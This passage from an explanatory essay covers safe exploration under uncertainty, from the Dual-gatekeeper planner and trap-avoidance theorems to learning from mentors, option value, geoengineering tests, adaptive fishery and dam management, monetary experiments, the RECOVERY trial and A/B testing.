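A moving vehicle has this problem all the time, since each manoeuvre determines where the next one starts. Dual-gatekeeper handles it by planning the way back before the experiment begins. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, introduced the method, and Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, extended it. The planner knows the form of the vehicle's equations and a range for each unknown number, such as the drag coefficient. Each planning cycle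 has six steps:

1. The planner works out how to continue the mission using the midpoint of each range.
2. For several durations, it designs a probing manoeuvre that should reveal a lot about the unknown numbers without adding much to the mission's cost. It pairs each one with a backup plan that does no probing, and the vehicle switches to a safe continuation when the manoeuvre ends.
3. It checks both members of each pair for safety and discards the pair if either fails.
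4. It predicts how much more the manoeuvre will cost than the backup. It discards the pair if this extra cost, added to what earlier probes used, would exceed a fixed exploration budget.
5. It commits to the remaining manoeuvre that should narrow the ranges most, with a penalty for longer ones. If none remains, it follows a backup, and if it cannot verify a new backup, it continues with the plan it had already committed to.
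6. It removes the parameter values that the new measurements contradict, and plans again.

In step 3, the planner checks safety for a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, by drawing a tube around each path. The tube contains everywhere the aircraft could be under any drag value still in the range and any permitted disturbance. The tube around the probing path must miss all obstacles and end inside the tube around the backup path.

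Naveed and colleagues compared four planners in simulation, including one that never updated its ranges, one that learned passively from ordinary flying or driving, and one that used an information bonus. The table gives the time each planner took to reach its goal or complete a lap.

| Planner | Quadrotor, scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Racing car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | 18.68 s | 16.00 s | 15.94 s | 244.85 s |
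| Passive learning | 10.78 s | 11.76 s | 11.70 s | 77.10 s |
| Information bonus | 13.98 s | 11.96 s | 11.92 s | 77.90 s |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 9.96 s | 11.64 s | 11.54 s | 76.40 s |

Dual-gatekeeper was fastest every time, but passive learning alone achieved 91 per cent of its time savings in scenario 1, 96 to 97 per cent in the other two, and over 99 per cent on the racetrack. Ordinary flying was informative here because drag grows with the square of speed, while the disturbances that obscure it stay the same.

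The information bonus did worse than passive learning in all four cases, as it did in Klenske and Hennig's simulations. On the racetrack, the planner with the bonus spent 71 seconds of its lap on informative driving, compared with 10.5 seconds for Dual-gatekeeper. By the end, both had narrowed the range of possible values for the tyres' friction by more than 99.9 per cent, so the extra minute of probing added almost no information.

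Dual-gatekeeper used little of its budget in these tests (0.00 of 16.88 units in scenario 1 and 0.66 of 8 on the racetrack), so the results do not show how it behaves when probing has a high cost. The budget limits only the predicted cost, and the real cost can be higher. The planner also shares a weakness of the information bonus, because it ranks manoeuvres by how much they narrow the ranges and not by how much the mission will benefit.

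### A certified manoeuvre that broke a limit

The quadrotor's guarantee holds if the true drag coefficient is in the initial range, disturbances stay within a known limit, the planner measures the aircraft's state exactly, and a feasible backup exists at every replanning. The racing car's guarantee is weaker. Its backup follows the racing line for a while before driving slowly along the centre of the track, and the fast part isn't proven safe in advance. The planner therefore simulates each manoeuvre 1,000 times with random friction and disturbances, and accepts it if a statistical upper bound on the chance of failure is below a chosen tolerance.

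Naveed and colleagues tested three tolerances on a slippery track with a true friction coefficient of 0.45. After 0.3 seconds, the planner had narrowed the coefficient's possible range from 0.45–1.05 to 0.45–0.579. They then varied only the tolerance, keeping the candidate manoeuvres and random samples the same.

| Tolerance | Simulated failures of the chosen manoeuvre | Upper bound on failure | Result over eight seconds |
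| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0 of 1,000 | 0.7% | No violation |
| 5% | 22 of 1,000 | 4.1% | Tyre forces broke the limit |
| 10% | 66 of 1,000 | 9.4% | Tyre forces broke the limit |

The theorem allows some failures, so the violations do not contradict it. The true friction value, 0.45, was still in the planner's range, but it was at the lower edge, and the simulations treated every value up to 0.579 as equally likely. If the manoeuvre failed at all friction values below 0.4528 and no others, about 2.2 per cent of the simulations would fail, but the real car would fail every time. A rule like the quadrotor's, which required safety for every value in the range, would have rejected both manoeuvres.

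The certificate also covers only one planning step. A 4 per cent chance of failure in each of 20 independent steps gives a 56 per cent chance of at least one failure. Naveed and colleagues therefore say that these runs do not establish a failure rate for a whole lap.

### When the model has the wrong structure

A stricter rule would still not protect the car if its equations were wrong. Suppose they treat friction as a single constant, but the track is mostly dry, with a friction of 0.9, and has a wet bend where friction is 0.5. At the start, the planner's range includes both values, so a plan that is safe for the whole range can cope with the bend. Learning from a few dry corners might narrow the range to between 0.89 and 0.91. The planner would then no longer allow for the wet bend, and would certify a speed at which the car slides off it. Once the car is on the bend, no constant value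 will fit all the data, but by then the car is going too fast.

The planner experiments because its causal model may be wrong, but it uses the same model to certify that the experiment is safe. The certificate can cover every value of an unknown parameter in the model, but not a cause or causal link that the model omits. For example, the cardiologists could have used SafeOpt to choose flecainide doses, with a rule that extra heartbeats must stay rare. SafeOpt would have certified doses that suppressed the extra heartbeats, but those doses killed people through an effect that the rule did not measure.

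An independent monitor can help by checking whether the system is behaving as predicted. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes a flight test in which the experimenters switched on a fan that the aircraft's model did not include. The monitored aircraft detected the mismatch near the floor and a safety controller took over from the learning one, whereas the aircraft hit the ground several times when it flew without the monitor. Such a monitor needs some warning before harm occurs and a safety controller that still works when the model is wrong. After a mismatch is detected, the planner must compute a new safe set. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) notes that this can take too long while the system is running, and that shrinking the old set in the meantime tends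 to be overly conservative.

The planner can get that warning by taking small steps. On the stimulator's dial, a response of at least 4 at setting 3 allowed the planner to move two steps. Moving only one step would be safe even if the response could change twice as fast as the planner thought. But smaller steps usually reveal less, and they do not help if the harm begins abruptly or cannot be undone.

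The planner can also widen its set of models to include other causal graphs, such as one in which a drug affects survival directly. Fewer actions are then safe under every model, and perhaps none of those would teach the planner anything. The heart trial's investigators could not rule out that the drugs were deadly, so a rule requiring safety under every possible model would have forbidden the trial. They ran it with a board that could stop it early, which limited the number of deaths but could not prevent them all.

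## What if the experiment cannot be undone?

Nothing could bring back the patients who died in the heart trial, but doctors could learn from those deaths and treat later patients better. Some experiments remove even that chance because they lead into a trap, a state that the planner cannot leave and in which it does badly for ever. The seller stuck at a price of 6 could have escaped by charging 5 for a week, but a robot that has driven off a cliff cannot use what it learned.

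Most guarantees about learning don't cover irreversible mistakes. A typical guarantee is that the average regret per round tends to zero. This is possible if each mistake does limited harm and mistakes become rarer, but not if a single mistake lowers the reward in every later round. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways researchers exclude such mistakes. Some return the planner to its starting point after each attempt, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious way is to compare the planner only with the best it could still do from its current state. A planner that has left itself only bad options then counts as successful if it picks the best of them.

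No rule can guarantee a good result without further assumptions or outside help. In what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward for ever, the other leads to low reward for ever, and the planner cannot tell which is which. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 a round. Whatever rule the planner follows, there is a version of the problem in which it has at least an even chance of choosing wrongly. Its expected regret in that version is at least 500 over 1,000 rounds and grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

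### A planner that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study a planner that faces possible traps but still has to meet a fairly modest standard. In each round it chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It cannot rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including environments that never restart or repeat a state. The value V of a policy is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, so a value of 1 means the highest reward for ever. The planner is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

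V*(history) − V(history) → 0 with probability 1,

where V* is the best value still attainable after the same history. This standard forgives every past disaster, which makes it much easier to meet than low regret. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, had already designed a planner that meets it, called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

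The 2020 theorem shows what any such planner must eventually do:

1. Suppose that a recognisable situation keeps recurring, and that the planner tries some course of action there 100 times and then never again.
2. Imagine another environment that is identical to the real one until the 101st try, after which every reward is 1. A program could calculate its probabilities by adding a counter to the real environment, so the planner's guarantee has to cover it.
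3. Since the planner never makes the 101st try, it sees the same things in both environments and behaves in the same way.
4. In the imagined environment, one more try would be worth 1, and the planner keeps settling for less. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any number of tries, so the planner must go on trying every course of action for ever.
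5. If one of those courses has at least a probability ε of destroying the planner each time, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 per cent, that is 37 per cent after 100 tries and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

Every event therefore either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the planner stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. When the event is the planner's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call inaccessibility incapacitation, because anything able to act freely in the real world has ways of destroying itself. This interpretation is not part of the proof, and they concede that destruction might become inaccessible for esoteric reasons without any real loss of capacity.

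Step 4 assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the real environment has a value approaching 1. Without this assumption, a planner that already received nearly the maximum reward could safely stop exploring. Step 2 assumes that the planner takes every computable environment seriously, so the theorem doesn't apply to a planner that dismisses the idea that the 101st jump off a cliff leads to paradise. The theorem also puts no time limit on the destruction, which could come too late to matter in practice. Requiring the planner to be optimal only on average over time helps a little. Each event then either happens or stops being regularly accessible, so rare opportunities for destruction may remain.

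A planner can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee, but it may then stay wrong for ever. In an example from the 2020 paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the switch never happens. Reward in each round counts 10 per cent less than in the round before. At the start there is a one-in-four chance that the second action already gives 1, so trying it once is worth 0.59, against 0.5 for the safe action. If it still gives 0 in round 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 is 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most 0.46. A planner that maximises expected reward then stays with the safe action. If the other action switches to 1 in round 1,000, the planner will miss half the available reward from then on without detecting the loss.

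People accept losses of this kind. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

### Asking for help

A planner can also learn about a dangerous action without trying it, by deferring to a mentor who already acts in the same environment. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that explores only by sometimes letting the mentor choose the action. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choice. They prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

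They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of its steps and earned more than the mentor did. It also earned more than Inq and two other asymptotically optimal planners, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but it can still enter a trap while exploiting what it has learned, if it generalises badly.

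In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) ask how much help a planner needs to avoid catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. At each step the planner sees an input and either acts or asks what a mentor would do. Its payoff is the probability of getting through that step without catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The planner's total extra risk compared with the mentor's therefore has to tend to zero as the number of steps grows, because even a low average risk per step can add up to a large total.

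The planner never observes these probabilities. It can carry advice from one situation to another only through an assumption called local generalisation:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and π is the mentor's policy. Using the mentor's advice for x′ in situation x raises the probability of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

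Even so, in the worst case, a planner whose rate of asking tends to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of steps grows. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose L is 1 and there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. Even if every question concerns a different section, the planner has to guess in the other 9,000 and will be wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The planner takes about 450,000 such actions, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

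The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a planner could learn if mistakes were harmless. For example, the mentor might be a driver who brakes whenever the gap ahead falls below some fixed length, so the planner has only that length to learn. In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm for such cases, the planner keeps a weight on each candidate policy. It queries the mentor at random moments and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer, which makes mistakes rare. Before taking an action, it also queries the mentor if the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose that action, so any mistake it does make adds little risk. Its total regret and its rate of queries both tend to zero as the number of steps grows.

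The 2025 paper extends this to a planner that also seeks reward, in a world with infinitely many states, irreversible changes and no resets. It measures regret by comparing the planner's reward with the mentor's when both start from the same point and follow their own paths, so regret includes everything a planner loses after falling into a trap. Regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than time. The proof shows that a planner with a small enough total risk of catastrophe also visits nearly the same states as the mentor, and so has similar opportunities for reward.

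The improvement can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the share of steps in which the planner asks falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constant factors. With one number and a million steps, that is about 3 per cent. With ten numbers it is 53 per cent, and reducing it to 1 per cent would take about 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. A set of examples collected beforehand could reduce the need for questions.

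These guarantees are relative to the mentor, so a planner can meet them and still cause a catastrophe if the mentor would have caused one. A cardiologist who trusted flecainide in 1988 would have taught a planner to prescribe it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor acts safely almost all the time, it may be better to avoid the application. An earlier method by Vanessa Kosoy, which the 2025 paper describes, needs a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The planner can then approach the best possible reward even if the mentor does not, but the method assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses.

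The planner must also recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. The algorithms assume it can measure perfectly how much a situation differs from earlier ones, but doing this reliably remains an open problem. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray reaches 3 millimetres, a planner that compares only sizes will still treat spots on either side of that threshold as almost the same. A missing variable causes the same problem. If the racing car's inputs do not include whether the road is wet, a wet bend looks like any other and the car does not ask for help. A planner with the wrong causal model may therefore fail to ask in the situations where that model will mislead it.

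### When waiting beats both acting and testing

Sometimes a planner will learn the answer without a probe or a mentor. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be more willing to postpone an irreversible action. Waiting has an option value because the planner can still use the information when it comes.

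Suppose a council can drain a wetland to create farmland worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 30 per cent chance that the wetland protects a town from floods, in which case draining it also causes damage of 30 a period. The expected gain from draining is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 a period. Before the second period begins, a study of old flood records will show whether the wetland protects the town.

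- If the council drains everything now, it expects a gain of 2 over the two periods.
- If it drains a tenth now as a test, it expects 0.1 in the first period. It then either drains the rest and gains 10, or loses 2 on the part it cannot restore. The total is 0.1 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.5.
- If it waits, it gains nothing in the first period, and in the second it drains the wetland only if that is harmless. This is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

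The table shows how the best choice changes with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Drain everything now | Drain a tenth now | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draining is permanent and the study will report | 2 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Draining is permanent and there is no study | 2 | 6.5 | 1 |
| The council can restore the wetland, and the study will report | 8 | 7.1 | 7 |
| Land not drained now becomes useless for farming | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |

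A council that treated the decision as now or never would compare 2 with 0 and drain the wetland. Waiting is worth 7 with the study and 1 without it, so the option value is 6. Without a study, the council learns nothing by waiting, and the test is the best choice. If the council can restore the wetland at no cost, it should drain everything at once, since it can reverse the decision once it has the study's results.

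In the last row, delay also does irreversible harm. If salt water will ruin any land that the council doesn't drain now, the study's results will come too late to help, and the small test would leave nine-tenths of the land to be ruined. The best choice is then to drain all the land now, even though the council has a 30 per cent chance of regretting it. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore not always a reason to wait, because waiting can also permanently remove options.

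### Simulations, pilots and staged release

A planner can sometimes experiment on a simulation, run a pilot on a small part of the system, or release a change in stages. A simulation includes only the causal links its builders put in, so it can't reveal one they missed. A pilot shows only the effects that appear at its scale and before it ends. Staged release can reveal effects that appear only at a larger scale, but it protects the planner only if harm shows up before the next stage and the planner can still turn back.

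All these limits matter in solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The most studied method is to release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms reflective droplets, as it does after a large volcanic eruption. In 2010 researchers argued that nobody could test the climate's response without in effect deploying the method. Sulphur added to an existing cloud makes the droplets grow, and larger droplets cool less per tonne, so a small release into clean air cannot show how well a lasting cloud would work. Natural variations in the climate would also hide the effects of a small release. Mount Pinatubo released 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991 and cooled the planet by about 0.5 °C, but eruptions that released 1.5 and 2 million tonnes in 2008 and 2009 had no measurable effect on the climate.

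By their account, a useful test would need a large release for about ten years. In models, releasing 5 million tonnes a year cools the planet but also weakens summer rains in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water for more than 2 billion people. If the release stopped abruptly, the suppressed warming would arrive much faster than it would have without the experiment.

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, reply that smaller tests can still be informative. Droplet formation happens on a small scale, so researchers can study it outdoors, though imperfectly, with releases far too small to affect the climate. To study the climate's response, they propose varying the amount of reflected sunlight in a regular rhythm and looking for changes in temperature and rainfall that follow the same rhythm. They estimated from a climate model that a ten-year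 test, at about a tenth of the strength needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, would put an upper limit on the temperature response with 90 per cent confidence. But that limit would be 1.5 °C above the best estimate, a wide margin given that the model's response to a doubling is 2.2 °C. Measuring the response to within 25 per cent would take several decades, even with a test more than twice as strong.

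No short test can reveal effects that take a long time to develop, such as changes in ocean circulation. A short test can also mislead us about rainfall, because land cools faster than the sea and the difference affects the monsoon. In the model, India's rainfall changed about six times as much per degree of global cooling when sunlight varied over two years as when it varied over 64 years. Anyone who applied the short test's result directly to long-term use would greatly overestimate the loss of rain.

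The reply does not fully answer the objection about droplet growth, because MacMynowski and colleagues dimmed the sun directly in their model and did not simulate droplets. The two sides are partly discussing different causal links. Small releases can test how droplets form, but testing how the whole climate responds over decades requires a large and sustained intervention. The UN Environment Programme considers present models poorly equipped to predict real-world outcomes, according to the summary that de Richter (2026, *UNEP*) circulated.

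*A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) follows the reply's approach. It describes a programme by the organisation Reflective, modelled on the phases of clinical trials. Model estimates of how much cooling a tonne of sulphur would produce now differ by a factor of about two, and about 40 per cent of that difference comes from how droplets form and grow. The first outdoor phase would release about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in all, one part in 500,000 of the yearly amount in the 2010 argument. Reflective estimates that this phase could reduce the uncertainty about cooling by a quarter, and that a larger, sustained release could bring the reduction to about two-thirds. Before each larger phase, reviewers would check the evidence against criteria set in advance and could stop the programme.

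Reflective argues that laboratory work and volcanoes cannot replace the outdoor releases, partly because an aircraft leaves a narrow plume that behaves differently from a volcanic cloud. The British funding agency ARIA takes a similar view and will pay for small outdoor experiments where models cannot answer essential questions, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office (POST), counts five such experiments in ARIA's programme.

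Delay has a downside here too. Gruener estimates that a well-informed decision on whether to begin cooling is at least ten years away, even with prompt and well-coordinated funding. MacMynowski and colleagues warned in 2011 that anyone who wanted the option by 2050 would have to begin climate-scale tests decades earlier, or decide on full use without enough information.

The stages may also be harder to separate in practice than in a plan. *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments* (Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues, 2026) finds that many plausible experiments are neither clearly small nor clearly large, and that the rules for these are underdeveloped. The larger release in Reflective's plan would need aircraft, storage and ground facilities close to those needed for deployment. Reflective acknowledges that deciding to go ahead with it would probably mean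 deployment was already under serious consideration.

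## What have deliberate experiments on live systems taught, and what did they cost?

Nobody has tried solar geoengineering at full scale, so the case for testing it rests on estimates. In other fields, people have experimented on systems that others depended on, or calculated in detail what they would gain by doing so.

### Fish and sandbars

Ecologists adopted both the idea of dual control and its name. Walters and Hilborn (1975), in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, observed that fishery managers usually fitted a model to past catches and then acted as if it were true. A fishery managed this way can get stuck at the wrong level, like the seller who always charged 6.

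Their main example was the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in Canada. Adults return from the sea, boats catch some of them, and the rest spawn the next generation. In the three years out of four when runs are small, managers had apparently limited the number of spawners for fear of overcrowding the spawning grounds. The best-fitting curve of a standard type seemed to support them:

returning adults = S × e^(1.9 − 0.44S),

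where S is the number of spawners and both numbers are in millions. On this curve, returns peak at about 2.3 million spawners and then fall. Walters and Hilborn thought it equally reasonable that returns level off without falling. The table compares the fitted curve with an invented one of that kind, 20S / (S + 3.5).

| Spawners | Returning adults, fitted curve | Returning adults, levelling curve |
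| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 million | 2.7 million | 2.5 million |
| 1 million | 4.3 million | 4.4 million |
| 3 million | 5.4 million | 9.2 million |

A manager who never lets more than a million fish spawn can hardly tell these curves apart. Letting 3 million spawn once would reduce that year's catch by 2 million. If the fitted curve is right, the next generation would make up about half of that loss. If the levelling curve is right, the manager could raise the steady catch from 3.4 million to 6.2 million. The result would take about four years, and one test would not be conclusive because survival at sea varies. Walters and Hilborn applied a formal decision procedure to the real data and concluded that an experimental increase in spawners would be worthwhile.

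In a 1986 book, Walters argued that scientific understanding of fish and wildlife would come more from managing them experimentally than from basic research. Ecologists call this active adaptive management. In the passive version, managers update their model but do not run deliberate experiments.

The operators of Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River, have run such experiments. Sandbars downstream in the Grand Canyon serve as campsites and habitat, and sand blown from them covers archaeological sites and protects the sites from erosion. The sandbars have shrunk since the dam was completed in 1963, because it traps most of the sand and prevents the spring floods that used to lift sand onto the banks. The experiments tested whether short artificial floods could rebuild the sandbars with the sand that still arrives from tributaries.

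Operators of Glen Canyon Dam released experimental floods nine times between 1996 and 2023, according to the US Geological Survey's *High-Flow Experiments on the Colorado River*. Each flood lasted a few days, at 890 to 1,270 cubic metres of water a second, compared with 230 to 480 in ordinary operation. National Parks Traveler, citing the survey's findings, reported that the 60-hour release of March 2008 widely enlarged sandbars and camping areas. Ordinary flows then wore the bars down again. The Department of the Interior's *Glen Canyon Dam High-Flow Experiments Provide Insights for Future Flow Management* reports that floods rebuild sandbars when they come soon after tributaries have delivered new sand, and operators now wait for that sand.

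A 60-hour release at the top of the range lets through about 200 million cubic metres more water than usual. The water still reaches the next reservoir, but the operators can't save it for hours of high electricity demand, and any water beyond the turbines' capacity generates no power.

The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's, since there is only one such river and its sand supply changes from year to year. Topping, Rubin and colleagues (2010) noted in *Sediment-transport during three controlled-flood experiments on the Colorado River* that the riverbed probably held more sand in 1996 than in 2004 or 2008, and they still considered it an open question whether floods could sustain the bars. Many bars later grew after each of the first three floods under a new protocol that allowed more frequent releases, and USGS suggested that frequent floods might reverse the decline.

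Many other programmes never ran an experiment. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, reviewed attempts on rivers and coasts and found that many had produced neither useful models nor good experimental plans. The models had to link changes in water flow over hours with ecological effects over years. Managers considered experiments too expensive to monitor or too risky for sensitive species, and some researchers and officials saw them as a threat to their existing programmes. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, concluded that adaptive management had so far been more influential as an idea than as a practical way of learning about ecosystems.

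### Interest rates

Central banks face a similar choice, because they don't know exactly how interest rates affect inflation and unemployment. The economist William Brainard showed in 1967 why this uncertainty should make them cautious. Suppose inflation is one point above target, and the bank thinks that each one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Under certainty equivalence, the bank would raise the rate by 2 points. The rise that minimises the expected squared miss is 0.5 / (0.5² + 0.25²), or 1.6 points.

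Brainard considered a single decision. Prescott (1972), in *The Multi-Period Control Problem Under Uncertainty*, considered a series of decisions and found that experimentation becomes important when the effect of an action is very uncertain. Wieland (1998), in *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*, balanced caution against experimentation in a simple model of the economy. The best policy was noticeably more aggressive than Brainard's, even when uncertainty was fairly low. It was still usually gentler than the certainty-equivalent policy, except when uncertainty was very high and inflation was close to target.

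*Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation in the Days of Samuelson* (Cogley, Colacito and Sargent, 2005) estimates how much the United States would have gained from deliberate experiments with monetary policy. The government in the paper considers two models that fit American data from 1948 to 1963 almost equally well. In the first, named after Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, higher inflation lowers unemployment even when everyone expects it. In the second, named after Robert Lucas, only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, so the best policy is to aim for zero inflation.

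They compared two governments that both update their beliefs by Bayes' rule every quarter. One takes future learning into account when it plans, while the other plans as if its beliefs will never change. Experimenting improved the expected outcome by well under 1 per cent. The table gives the median number of quarters each government needed to become almost certain of the true model, starting with unemployment at its natural rate.

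| True model | Initial probability of the true model | With experiments | Without experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samuelson and Solow | 1% | 247 | 267 |
| Samuelson and Solow | 50% | 39 | 45 |
| Lucas | 1% | 97 | 107 |
| Lucas | 50% | 87 | 93 |

Across all their cases, experimenting saved about two years, or 10 per cent of the waiting time. The larger differences in the table come from how much a government learns from ordinary policy. A government that believes in the trade-off keeps changing inflation to fight unemployment, and so tests its belief without meaning to, while one that believes Lucas keeps inflation near zero and has to wait for chance events to correct it.

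In the 2007 published version, Cogley and colleagues attributed the small gain to random shocks, which already provide plenty of unintentional experiments. These shocks help the government learn, unlike the inflation data that misled Sargent's government in the earlier example, because here the government gives some probability to the true model from the start. It also knows every coefficient in both models, which makes learning unusually easy.

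A central bank may have more to gain from planning for learning when the economy has changed. In *Monetary Policy, Parameter Uncertainty and Optimal Learning*, Wieland (1999) simulated the uncertainty that followed German reunification. He found that a policy that ignored its effect on what the bank learned could leave inflation too high for a long time. A policy that took this effect into account made that less likely and stabilised the economy significantly better.

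All these estimates of gains and losses come from models. Cogley and colleagues quote Lucas and the former central banker Alan Blinder, who both opposed experimenting on a real economy to gain knowledge. Cogley and colleagues suggest that such critics may doubt that either model is right, and add that a badly designed experiment can easily be worse than no experiment.

### Treating patients in a pandemic

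Early in 2020, doctors had no proven drug for COVID-19. Many wanted to prescribe antimalarial drugs such as hydroxychloroquine immediately, while researchers wanted trials first. Derek Angus's *Optimizing the Trade-off Between Learning and Doing in a Pandemic* (2020) describes this dispute as a conflict between exploitation and exploration. Angus argued for doing both together, by treating patients in a way that also produces evidence.

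Britain's RECOVERY trial tested Covid-19 treatments on ordinary hospital wards. A computer randomly assigned consenting patients to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several drugs. Hydroxychloroquine was a candidate because it slowed the virus in laboratory cells. Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, might calm the immune reaction that was damaging patients' lungs, or it might weaken their defences against the virus. The table shows how many patients died within 28 days.

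| Drug and patients | Deaths on the drug | Deaths with usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hydroxychloroquine, all patients | 421 of 1,561 (27.0%) | 790 of 3,155 (25.0%) |
| Dexamethasone, all patients | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) |
| Dexamethasone, on a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Dexamethasone, on oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Dexamethasone, no oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The investigators announced both results in June 2020, less than three months after they enrolled the first patient. Hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths. The death rate was slightly higher among patients who received it, but that difference may be due to chance. Dexamethasone saved lives among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator, but it showed no benefit in the others and may have harmed them.

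If the usual-care group had died at the same rate as the dexamethasone group, about 120 more of its patients would have lived. Those deaths count as regret, but the trial did not cause them, because most of these patients would have received the same usual care without it. NHS England later estimated that dexamethasone had saved 22,000 lives in Britain by March 2021.

Medical ethics allows doctors to randomise patients only when there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better, a condition known as equipoise. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that this uncertainty has to exist among experts as a group, so a doctor who leans towards one drug can still enrol patients as long as informed colleagues disagree. If every doctor had to be undecided, many worthwhile trials could not begin, because a trial can be useful even when its planner is fairly sure of the answer.

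The public may object to an experiment even when experts are uncertain which policy is better. Meyer and colleagues (2019) asked 5,873 people in 16 studies about policies and experiments that compared them. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist and can print it on their badges or hang it on the wall. People generally accepted either policy for every patient, but many objected to assigning patients to one or the other at random to compare them.

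Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied that such averages can mislead. Suppose half of the respondents rate the badge 5 and the poster 1, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy then averages 3. If everyone rates the experiment 1 because it includes the policy they dislike, it looks less popular than either policy, although nobody rates it below the policy they dislike. In response, Heck and colleagues (2020) had the same people rate both policies and the experiment, and many still rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. But Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023) concluded that aversion to experiments does not appear to generalise. The aversion therefore seems real in some settings, but a hospital can't assume that its own patients share it.

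### Websites and servers

Software companies randomise far more often than hospitals do. In an online A/B test, a company shows some users the current version of a product and others a changed version, then compares what they do. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report in *Introduction and Motivation* that large firms run thousands to tens of thousands of these tests a year.

Each test checks a team's belief that a change it has built will cause an improvement. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) reported that at Microsoft a third of tested ideas significantly improved the measure they targeted, a third made no significant difference, and a third made it worse. Buteau's *Lessons from Ronny Kohavi* quotes Kohavi as saying that about 85 per cent failed at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where engineers had already made many of the easier improvements. Teams also underrate good ideas. A change to Bing's advertisements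 that nobody had considered urgent raised revenue by 12 per cent, or more than $100 million a year in the United States.

A bad change costs little if a test catches it. Suppose a change lowers sales by 2 per cent. Showing it to half the users for two weeks loses about 0.04 per cent of a year's sales, while releasing it untested and leaving it in place for a year loses 2 per cent.

The high failure rate also makes apparent successes less reliable. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, warn that people often misunderstand these tests. Suppose 150 of 1,000 ideas work and tests detect 120 of them (80 per cent). If 2.5 per cent of the other 850 look like improvements by chance, that adds 21 false successes, so about 15 per cent of apparent successes are false. Repeating each successful test would leave 96 real improvements and probably no more than one false one.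 This is practical for a company because a second test usually takes only days or weeks.

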